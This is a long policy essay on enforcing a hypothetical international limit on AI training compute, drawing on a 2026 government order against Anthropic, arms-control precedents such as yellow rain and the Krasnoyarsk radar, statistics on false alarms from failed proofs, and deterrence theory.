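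The same department also controlled when the order ended. It first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then terminated the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to assign research teams to keep them in line with government priorities. The power to lift the order thus became a means of bargaining over the company's future conduct. One department judged the case, decided on the order and lifted it, while Anthropic carried out the order against itself.

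The episode also raised the suspicion of selective enforcement, in which an Enforcer punishes one party for conduct it tolerates in others. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security found it unclear why the June order singled out one developer, and noted that some observers suspected a connection to the earlier dispute. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI was apparently limiting its GPT 5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

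Cryptographic verification could make selective enforcement easier to see. If five developers published training proofs, three failed the same check and only one was penalized, anyone could ask why. The government might have a good answer, such as a difference in the size of the training runs, but it would have to give one. This works only if the results are public, because if only the government receives them, it can choose which failures to mention.

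### A middle power

Now suppose the data center is in one of the dozen smaller signatories, a prosperous country that buys its chips abroad and sells most of its goods to the two rival powers. Either rival could hurt it without the other's help, and so could the country that supplies its chips or a group of its neighbors acting together. More actors can impose sanctions here than in the superpower case, and the accused country can block them only if a powerful ally protects it.

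However, the middle power could seldom impose a comparable penalty on either rival, even with perfect evidence of a violation. It also depends on decisions in which it has no vote. The June order cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else, although their governments had broken no rule. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unclear whether the US government's unpublished framework for frontier models prevents developers from sharing those models with other governments.

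Such a country probably has the most to gain from public proofs, which could help it defend its own declared training runs and decide whether to join sanctions against a third state. But a rival that wanted a pretext could instead accuse it of using undeclared compute.

### A superpower on the deciding body

The argument for centralization is strongest when the suspected violator is one of the two rival powers and also sits on the body that decides on enforcement. Nuclear safeguards work similarly. The IAEA checks compliance and, as Baker and colleagues note, refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council, where five permanent members hold vetoes.

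If the fourteen members of the invented agreement copied that arrangement, the accused power could block a sanction alone. If they removed its veto and required only eight votes, the council would have the legal authority to act, but eight small states would still be unable to stop a superpower's training run. The superpower's rival would have most of the capacity to do so, and it would be accuser, interested party and Enforcer at once. If public proofs convinced the smaller members that the accusation was true, their agreement might persuade the rival to act or make its action look more legitimate, but the rival would still bear most of the burden and risk.

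Many states could therefore share in judging violations while the rival alone still carried out the sanction. That would improve on a system in which the rival also controls the evidence, but it would not give smaller members a way to act if the rival declined. The rival might decline because it wanted to train a similar model itself.

### Whether a government should be able to stop training

After the June episode, many people who favor regulation wanted the government to have the same power under better rules. Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes that the government be able to block training, internal deployment and commercial releases that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland quotes the passage, in which Amodei adds that such decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgments. Anthropic had taken a similar position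 in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but that the order against it had met none of the standards of a fair process.

The case for a central power rests on coverage and speed. Leading developers had already signed an accord at the White House in September to police themselves, but a voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for going further: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A government can also stop a run while it is under way. Lifland supports the power despite "many huge problems", arguing that companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own.

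Lifland also expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, which gives power to the official who decides what counts as a match. Lifland's group prefers caps on the compute that companies may spend on AI research and development. Meters and proofs could check a numerical cap more directly, leaving an official less room to favor or punish a particular company, though the cap is a cruder rule.

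David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that dominant firms shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his reasoning that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many small custom models that businesses use could not support them. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September for disciplining AI through product liability instead of an approval regime. Amodei wants both regulation and liability.

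Sacks's objection is stronger against audits and paperwork than against the power to block a dangerous run. A threshold such as 10^25 operations would spare most small models, and Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, partly to limit government overreach. But a high threshold gives up some safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those users can download and strip of safeguards. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to cover these models, verification costs would fall on the firms Sacks has in mind.

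Incumbents might also gain from a system that isn't called licensing. On June 2, ten days before the Anthropic order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised a new executive order for keeping government review of models voluntary. But in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that the process could become gatekeeping that favors established firms and gives future administrations leverage over developers. The Center for American Progress later concluded that the June order had done much of this, turning the framework into licensing that was "voluntary" in name only.

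Other critics worry more about what officials could do with the power than about which companies benefit. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in court. In the group's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) describe the administration's approach to AI safety as haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Neither objection depends on the evidence being weak, because a government that can prove a violation beyond doubt can still use it as a pretext against a company it dislikes for other reasons.

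The most serious abuse would be a seizure of power. An administration that could halt every private training run might exempt a project of its own and end up with the only advanced models in the country. Elections and courts would normally restrain it, but they work slowly, and the models might help it evade them. Accurate monitoring would make a seizure of power easier by showing the administration which competitors were still training.

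Baker and colleagues see a related danger in verification itself, which can centralize information and power if governments adopt it without restraint. They urge particular caution with mechanisms that also enforce rules, such as tamper-proof hardware that blocks forbidden uses. Whoever controls hardware that can stop the chips can judge a violation, decide on a sanction and carry it out in a single act, whereas a meter only provides a reading, and someone must still decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Amodei's administrative process would put a similar check into law if someone outside the deciding agency could overturn its decision. Either safeguard adds parties who can block enforcement, and in a real emergency one of them might be protecting the violator.

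## When a proof fails or never arrives

The evidence available to whoever can stop a training run will usually be a failed check or a proof that missed its deadline, and rarely a confession. A developer that followed every rule can still fail a check or miss a deadline.

### Five problems that look alike

Suppose that the developer in the invented case had declared its run and agreed to submit a proof every month. Five things could then go wrong:

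- The developer makes a false statement, for instance by reporting 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, when its chips performed 4 × 10^25. This breaks the agreement whether or not anyone finds out.
- A check fails. The auditor repeats a training step and gets a different hash from the one in the log.
- A proof is missing. The deadline passes and the agency has received nothing.
- The developer refuses to cooperate. It has the logs but will not let the auditor test them, or its government turns inspectors away.
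- Someone has compromised a device, such as a network tap or a chip that signs messages. Results that the device passed earlier then become doubtful too. The culprit could be the developer, a supplier, or a rival's intelligence service that wants the developer to look guilty.

Researchers have broken commercial secure hardware, so a valid signature does not rule out a compromised device.

The agency would usually see only a failed check or a missing proof, and would have to work out the cause. Protecting privacy makes this harder. As Baker and colleagues point out, a test leaks the least information if it outputs only yes or no. But an auditor who sees only a no cannot tell whether the log was forged or damaged.

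### How honest developers fail checks

Some mismatches come from arithmetic. The order of parallel additions affects both rounding and the result when a number grows too large for its format. Baker and colleagues give the example of a chip that stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and caps anything larger at 127. If the chip adds 50 to 127 and then subtracts 50, it gets 77, but it gets 127 if it cancels the two 50s first. A software update can also cause mismatches by changing how a program rounds after division, so that the auditor's machines no longer reproduce last month's results.

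In mixture-of-experts models, which part of the model handles a request can depend on the other requests that arrive at the same time. The auditor then has to repeat the whole batch to get the same answer. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible for finished models if developers record their random settings, keep batches together and use consistent arithmetic.

Hardware faults are rarer. Of two studies they cite, one found at most about one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at most about 30. Counting each chip as one device, the 20,000 chips in the invented case would probably have no such error in sixty days. Across the world's 20 million or so frontier chips, the same rates would mean roughly 180 to 5,300 errors a year, few of them in steps an auditor sampled. Repeating the computation would expose most of these.

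Lost records are harder to fix. A disk failure can destroy part of a log, and a signing key can expire in the middle of a run because somebody forgot to renew it. The developer may also have deleted data on purpose to protect its customers. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for perhaps only a few days if no discrepancy has appeared. If an auditor asks for the data a month later, the developer will be unable to produce it even though it did nothing wrong.

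### Why most failures could be false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a Prover that broke no rule fails a check. Even a fairly accurate check can produce more false alarms than real detections if violations are rare.

Suppose an agency carries out 10,000 checks a year, 10 of them on Provers that are breaking the rules. The check catches 95 percent of violations, but 0.5 percent of honest Provers also fail it. The agency can expect 9.5 true detections and about 50 false alarms (0.005 × 9,990). Only 16 percent of the failures (9.5 of 59.5) come from violators.

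A second check with the same error rates helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. About 9 violators would fail both checks, but only 0.25 honest Provers would, so 97 percent of double failures would be violations. However, if the agency acted only on double failures, it would miss about one violation in ten instead of one in twenty.

Independence matters a great deal because an outdated software library or a badly calibrated meter will produce the same wrong result each time. The table shows what happens if some false alarms always recur because they have a lasting cause like these.

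| | Violators | Honest Provers | Share of failures that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one check | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Fail two checks, errors independent | 9.0 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Fail two checks, 1 false alarm in 20 recurs | 9.0 | 2.7 | 77% |
| Fail two checks, half of false alarms recur | 9.0 | 25 | 26% |

The second check should therefore use a different method, with different equipment and preferably different people. If a repeated training step does not match, power readings or staff interviews are more informative than repeating it again on the same machines.

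These error rates are invented, and Song's tests, which produced no false rejections, suggest that real rates could be much better. If one honest check in 10,000 failed, a single failure would mean a violation about 90 percent of the time. But Song's tests did not cover lost logs, expired keys or clerical mistakes, which may be more common causes of failure in honest checks.

At the invented rates, a rule that automatically punished every failed check would penalize five honest Provers for each violator. Suppose the penalty were a week's shutdown of a 20,000-chip data center. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, each shutdown would cost $6.7 million, and the 50 false alarms would cost honest operators about $336 million a year. An operator could also get a competitor shut down by tampering with its meter. It makes more sense for a failed check to trigger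 a second, different check automatically, and for people to decide on anything costly or hard to reverse.

### Responses short of punishment

Baker and colleagues describe five ways to respond to ambiguous findings, roughly in order of severity. The milder responses preserve most of the Prover's privacy and give the Verifier little power.

The easiest response is to request clarification. The agency asks why the hashes differ, and the developer might reply that it updated its software in the third week. This step gives the agency only the right to ask and receive an answer, and a guilty developer can use the time to prepare a story.

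In a focused investigation, the Verifier applies its ordinary methods more intensively to one site or group of people. The agency in the invented case could check 4,300 segments of the run instead of 300. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility. Because these investigations are expensive for Provers, they have a reason to keep good records, but the Verifier can also harass a Prover by investigating it repeatedly.

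More intrusive verification reduces privacy the most. The Prover could first let a test output more than a yes or a no. A few kilobytes of output might expose an algorithm or some training data, though copying a large model could take terabytes. Next, the Prover's own employees could examine its declarations, and if that didn't resolve the problem, the Verifier's staff could read the code. An honest developer with a persistent software fault might therefore lose the secrecy that had persuaded it to accept verification, and a rival that wanted to see the code would have a motive to cause such a fault.

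In an emergency, the Verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the developer turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A pause reveals no secrets, but it lets the Verifier halt a company's business on suspicion, and it gives no assurance about hidden clusters. The parties could limit this power by making every pause expire after, say, ten days unless a council voted to extend it.

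Finally, Enforcers could impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest this to stop a Prover from building a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. It works badly for single failures, because even if the agency cut every fine to 16 percent of its full amount to reflect its doubts, honest Provers would still pay 84 percent of the total fines. Repeated failures are better evidence, because an honest developer that undergoes 20 checks a year has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of failing three or more, again assuming that its failures are independent.

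The agency would not always start with the gentlest response. If it believed a dangerous run was still under way, it might need to require a pause before seeking an explanation.

### Yellow rain and the standard of proof

One of the worst evidence disputes in arms control began in September 1981, when the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with fungal toxins for use as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some had brought out leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding the toxins in samples from the alleged attacks.

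*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) recounts how this evidence was discredited. In January 1982, a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mainly pollen. So were at least 100 other samples. Two years later, researchers in Thailand, including Meselson, watched a swarm of wild honeybees release a shower of feces that left hundreds of thousands of identical-looking spots over an acre or more. Refugees who saw such spots on leaves identified them as the poison.

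The toxin results were also doubtful. The Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with substantial amounts of the same toxins, so traces on its equipment could have contaminated the samples. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no toxins in any of them, and a British laboratory found none in about 70 samples. In 1987 a report from the US military's medical intelligence center listed 24 positive results among 146 people tested only for comparison. The other laboratories provided a more independent check than a second test at Minnesota, which might have repeated the error.

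Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents. The scientific dispute is largely over, but the US government never formally withdrew its charge that such weapons were used. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) notes that the government was still repeating the charge in its official report that year.

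Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, is less certain. He reports the defenders' argument that the toxins can disappear from a leaf within a week, which might explain why later tests found nothing. He also leaves open whether the attackers may have used some other chemical. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment has shown them breaking down under the laboratories' storage conditions. Honeybees explain the yellow spots much better than a weapon does, but this explanation does not rule out every other attack that refugees described.

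One of Tucker's two lessons is that investigators should agree on their methods beforehand. American officials had asked refugees leading questions, and nobody had kept a reliable record of who handled the samples. Hashed and signed logs would help with record-keeping in AI cases, though they cannot show that a device recorded the right data.

The other lesson is that the standard of proof should depend on what the accuser wants to do. Tucker thinks the usual standard in civil lawsuits, that a violation is more likely than not, may be enough to express concern or justify a more intrusive inspection. Persuading other governments to punish a state should take something close to the proof that a criminal court requires. In the invented example, a single failed check makes a violation 16 percent likely, which does not meet even the civil standard. Two independent failures make it 97 percent likely,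 which easily meets that standard, but whether they justify a severe sanction is debatable, since about one in 37 of the Provers punished would be innocent.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official whom Tucker interviewed, objected that "the world is not a courtroom". He argued that waiting for scientific certainty would have risked thousands of lives, and that rigid standards would let future violators escape any penalty. The objection has some force for a training run that could finish within days. Tucker accepts that governments may sometimes have to act on imperfect evidence, but only if the remaining doubt comes from the limits of good methods rather than from careless work. He contrasts such cases with the 1998 American missile strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory, for which the public evidence was a single soil sample that had tested positive for an ingredient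 of nerve gas. No neutral laboratory had confirmed the result.

### Krasnoyarsk and the problem of who judges

Better evidence would not have settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar farther inland could help guide a nationwide missile defense. In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction in Siberia. According to NIPP, it was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

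The Soviet government acknowledged the radar but said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty did not restrict, and that no one could judge its purpose until it was running. The site was poorly suited to space tracking, and even critics of the Reagan administration found the explanation unconvincing. Still, three members of the US Congress who visited in 1987 decided that construction was not far enough along to count as a violation.

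The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed compliance with the treaty. The commission had no neutral members and could not overrule either side. A US secretary of defense once called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept" (quoted in Roberts). Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, read the commission's classified minutes and found little cooperation and much finger-pointing during the Reagan years. Even so, Chayes thought the continuing conversation was probably valuable in itself (*Security in an Age of Anxiety*, 2006).

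The commission never resolved the dispute, which moved gradually to ministers and presidents from 1985. The Soviet side made several offers. It would stop building if the United States stopped modernizing radars in Greenland and Britain, remove the equipment if Washington promised not to leave the treaty, or turn the site into an international space center. The United States insisted on dismantlement, and in September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to it without conditions. A month later his foreign minister admitted a "clear violation". NIPP credits both sustained American pressure and the change of government in Moscow, and doubts that US allies would have held out for six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

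A similar dispute concerned the meaning of "possessed". The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from possessing SS-23 missiles, but in 1990 Washington learned that there were some in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Paula DeSutter, a former head of the US State Department's verification bureau, explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that the charge of a violation depended on whether Moscow still possessed the missiles. The United States declared that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, but this did not settle who possessed them.

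The developer in the invented case could start the same kind of argument by insisting that its undeclared run was really a batch of small jobs. Negotiators could prevent some of these disputes by defining a run precisely, for instance as all computation that contributes to the same final weights. A third party would have to interpret the definition in the remaining cases.

Governments disagree about who that should be. Ifft observes that the United States can monitor its treaties with its own intelligence agencies and analysts, while many countries depend on the international bodies that implement them. Small countries therefore have more reason to want an independent judge, though Chayes notes that relying on such bodies has raised doubts about their objectivity and competence.

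### Challenge inspections and the burden of proof

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed rules for handling suspicion. Under Article IX, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification, and the other has ten days to respond. If the answer is inadequate, experts can examine the available information. If the doubt remains after sixty days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the member that raised it can request a special session of all members.

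A member can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. The treaty's Executive Council, a group of member states, has 12 hours to block an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. Blocking one requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If all fourteen members of the invented agreement sat on such a council, 11 of the 12 eligible to vote would have to vote to block an inspection.

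The accused may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it has the right and the obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". The inspectors report facts, and the council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the council can also consider charging the accuser for part of the inspection.

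Nobody had used this procedure by 2021, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, continues to prepare for one, and its council agenda (OPCW, 2025) includes a report on its readiness.

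Members do use the clarification procedure. On March 5, 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom submitted a joint request concerning Russia. Russia replied eight days later, within the deadline. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government demanded that Russia answer the questions "comprehensively". The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France sent the council another note about the exchange in May, so Russia's reply had not closed the matter, even though it was on time.

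For AI, the burden of proof would reasonably fall on whoever can most easily produce the evidence. A developer that has declared a run controls the logs and the machines, so after a failed check it should have to explain the mismatch or let the auditor repeat more of the work. But a state accused of hiding a data center cannot prove that no such building exists on its territory, so the accuser should have to name a location, which the state would then have to open to inspection.

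A refusal to cooperate could also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat it as a violation of its procedures, and that nuclear inspectors may presume a state that refuses has something to hide. Such a presumption works only if the strongest members accept it. Chayes recounts that the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that the United States could refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. The United States had not used this exemption when she wrote, but she thought it had set a bad example. If both rival powers in the invented agreement reserved the same right, either could turn inspectors away from a suspected data center and deny that its refusal was evidence of a violation.

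## Whether certain detection deters without severe punishment

If better methods removed most of these doubts, anyone who trained a large model in secret would almost certainly be caught, and mild penalties might then be enough. A developer who expected to pay even a modest fine would have little reason to cheat, so no government would need the power to ruin a company or threaten a rival. This is the strongest hope for verification, because even weak Enforcers could then deter cheating.

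### From Beccaria to Becker

The idea goes back to the 18th-century Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, who argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that "the certainty of a small punishment will make a stronger impression" than a harsher one that people hope to escape. To deter, he wrote, the harm from the punishment must still exceed the good that the offender expects from the crime, counting both how certain the punishment is and the loss of the expected advantage. He considered any severity beyond that tyrannical.

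Two centuries later an economist turned this into a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. If p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money and Y the income from the offense, the offender expects

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

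where U converts income into satisfaction. Becker agreed that a state could cut crime almost at will by raising p close to 1 and setting f above the gain. But police and courts cost money, and this led him to something close to the opposite of Beccaria's advice. To a person who is indifferent to risk, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a certain fine of $100, and the rare, heavy fine saves on police. In this model, probability matters more than severity only to people who enjoy taking risks.

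Offenders cannot pay a fine larger than their wealth. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders equals their entire wealth. If that fine is too small to deter them, the probability of catching them has to rise. Cheap cryptographic checks would weaken Becker's case for catching few offenders and punishing them heavily, because that case depends on detection being expensive.

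### Detection and sanction as separate chances

Becker's p is the chance of conviction, so it covers both catching offenders and punishing them. Verification improves mainly the first, which makes it useful to separate the two. Let p be the chance of detection, q the chance that detection brings a sanction, S the size of the sanction, and G a gain that the violator keeps even if someone punishes it. A risk-neutral violator holds back if

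p × q × S > G

With G at 100, a 50 percent chance of detection and a 10 percent chance that a sanction follows, S must exceed 2,000, or twenty times the gain. New monitoring equipment that raised the chance of detection to 95 percent would lower this only to about 1,053. If governments kept the old equipment but became willing to act on half of the violations they found, an S of just over 400 would be enough. Even perfect detection could only double p, whereas q could rise tenfold. If q is zero, no penalty deters anyone, however large it is.

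A sanction can also take away the gain, for instance if the Enforcer stops the run before there is a useful model. The violator then enjoys G only when it escapes, and the condition becomes p × q × (S + G) > G. The required penalty falls by exactly 100 in each case:

| Chance of detection | Chance that a sanction follows | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain | Penalty needed if the sanction removes the gain |
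|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 95% | 10% | 1,053 | 953 |
| 50% | 50% | 400 | 300 |
| 95% | 50% | 211 | 111 |
| 95% | 95% | 111 | 11 |

Removing the violator's gain hardly changes the penalty needed to deter in the first row. In the last row, it cuts that penalty from slightly more than the gain to about a tenth of it. Small punishments can therefore work, but only if detection and sanction are both nearly certain and the violator loses what it was after. The money it spent on the violation then also counts toward the penalty. At $2 per chip-hour, the sixty-day run in the invented case cost about $58 million, so a developer stopped on day thirty would have wasted about $29 million before paying any fine.

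The speed of punishment also affects deterrence. A company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year treats a fine of 400 due in five years as if it were 248 today. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of criminological research, notes that people always gain by delaying a fine but may prefer to get other punishments over with. He adds that researchers have studied speed much less than certainty or severity. In AI, speed matters mainly because only a fast Enforcer can intervene in a training run before it ends.

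The formula takes p as given, although a Verifier chooses how often to check. Game theorists model that choice as an inspection game. Suppose that a Prover gains 100 by cheating, a check costs the Verifier 2, catching a violation is worth 50 to the Verifier, and every check on a cheater leads to a penalty of 400. If the Verifier always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would waste money, but if it never checked, everybody would cheat. In equilibrium, the Verifier checks a quarter of the time (100 ÷ 400), and Provers cheat 4 percent of the time (2 ÷ 50).

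Doubling the penalty to 800 halves how often the Verifier checks and leaves cheating at 4 percent, while halving the cost of a check reduces cheating to 2 percent. This favors cheap automated checks over harsh penalties, but it assumes that the Verifier cannot commit in advance to a number of checks. If the agreement fixed the number of random checks, a higher penalty would again reduce cheating.

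### What criminologists have found

The research on individuals supports Beccaria's doubts about severity. Nagin singles out four careful studies of harsher sentences, and only one, of California's "three strikes" law, found that they deterred crime. That law threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third serious felony. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offense. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and faced the much tougher adult courts.

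Adding police reduces crime. In one randomized experiment, doubling patrols at crime hot spots cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's whole police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less. An undeclared training run resembles fraud more than robbery, because it happens indoors and leaves its traces in records. Meters and network taps at a known data center may work more like a patrol, because the operator knows they are there before it decides what to run.

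The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarizes Nagin's work with the claim that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This does not establish that detection alone is enough. Nagin describes certainty as a product of the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sanction, and nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. Hardly any of it tests whether people offend less when punishment reliably follows an arrest. An arrest is also a penalty in itself, since people can lose friends, their reputation or their job over it, whereas a suspicious meter reading has no consequences for a developer until somebody acts on it.

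Another experiment that Nagin discusses is closer to a Verifier's situation. It involved people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The court already knew who they were, so detection was complete. Researchers tested ways of getting them to pay and found that the imminent threat of jail worked well, even when the stay would be short. They called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin observes that they did not call it the miracle of certainty, because a certain consequence deters only if it is unpleasant. The penalty could be mild, but the threat depended on someone having the power to jail people.

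### Whether companies respond in the same way

The evidence that companies weigh penalties more carefully than burglars do is surprisingly weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) calculated 25 average effects from 265 eligible studies. Sixteen pointed toward less crime, but only four of those were statistically significant. The main results for whole companies are below. Positive numbers mean less offending. Correlations run from −1 to 1, while group comparisons are in standard deviations, so the two are not directly comparable.

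| What the studies examined | Type of measure | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group comparison | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
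| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group comparison | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

It is unclear from these numbers whether penalties work, because the interval from −1.10 to 1.50 includes both a large benefit and a large harm. All the studies in the table compared companies at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether sanctions changed behavior or regulators punished the worst offenders more. Studies with weaker designs also tended to find stronger deterrence. The most consistent evidence of deterrence is for combinations of measures. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reached the same conclusion from 80 effects in 58 studies, and recommends a mixture that includes regular inspections and some education or cooperation. The two reviews share most of their authors, so they are not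 independent.

Randomized inspections provide cleaner evidence. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. Some of the reduction may have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that employers had missed. Inspections of AI developers would not bring that part of the benefit, because a developer that hides a training run already knows what it is doing.

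A field experiment with an environmental regulator in India had a more discouraging result. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants increased compliance only slightly. An earlier working paper by Duflo and colleagues reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. The experiment therefore raised p in the formula substantially but left the other terms almost unchanged.

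Duflo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that random inspections mostly reached the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of all plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Both explanations can be true, since a regulator is most likely to impose a costly penalty on an extreme polluter. For AI, this suggests adding targeted checks to random ones, though that would give the Verifier more discretion over whom to investigate.

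### States that know they are being watched

In 2021 General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, proposed "deterrence by detection" against states such as China. The United States would show its adversaries that it could see everything they did and would publicize it. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, calls this a fallacy.

Trachtenberg's main example is Ukraine. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the United States released satellite images and an unusual amount of intelligence about the Russian buildup, and news organizations published likely invasion routes. The United States also threatened severe economic sanctions but declined to impose them early, arguing that Russia would then have nothing left to lose by invading. Detection was about as certain as it can be in international politics, but Russia still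 invaded. Its government evidently thought it could bear the consequences.

Supporters of Berger's idea cite November 2022, when the United States publicized intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack came. Nobody outside the Iranian government knows whether it had decided to attack, so this is weak evidence of deterrence. Trachtenberg's examples are biased toward failures, because a deterred attack seldom leaves a record. Russia's invasion of Ukraine still shows that exposure does not stop a determined state. Trachtenberg accepts that sharing intelligence helps allies stay united afterwards, so good detection can also raise q. The allies could impose sanctions on Russia without first arguing over whether it had invaded.

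### When the prize could outweigh any penalty

A developer or state might believe that the first model above some level of ability would bring a lasting economic or military lead. If that lead is worth 10,000 and the heaviest penalty anyone can impose is a loss of 1,000, even certain detection and certain punishment fail to deter. Even a 20 percent chance of the lead is worth 2,000, twice the penalty. Success could also protect the violator from punishment. A state with far better cyberweapons than its rivals might discourage any reaction, as Iklé warned, so q would fall just as G rose.

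The longer such a lead would last, the more serious the problem. If rivals could catch up within a few months, ordinary sanctions might cancel the gain. But nobody can be sure in advance how long the lead would last, and deterrence depends on how long the potential violator believes it would.

The best response is to stop the run before it finishes, so that the developer gains no lead. In the hypothetical case, the chips pass the threshold of 10^25 operations on day 15. If the monitoring devices reported weekly and an Enforcer cut the power on day 22, the developer would have completed about 37 percent of its training. But it would also have saved copies of the partly trained model, which fit on ordinary disks, and could resume training elsewhere. The Enforcer would therefore have to secure those copies or prevent the developer from using other large clusters.

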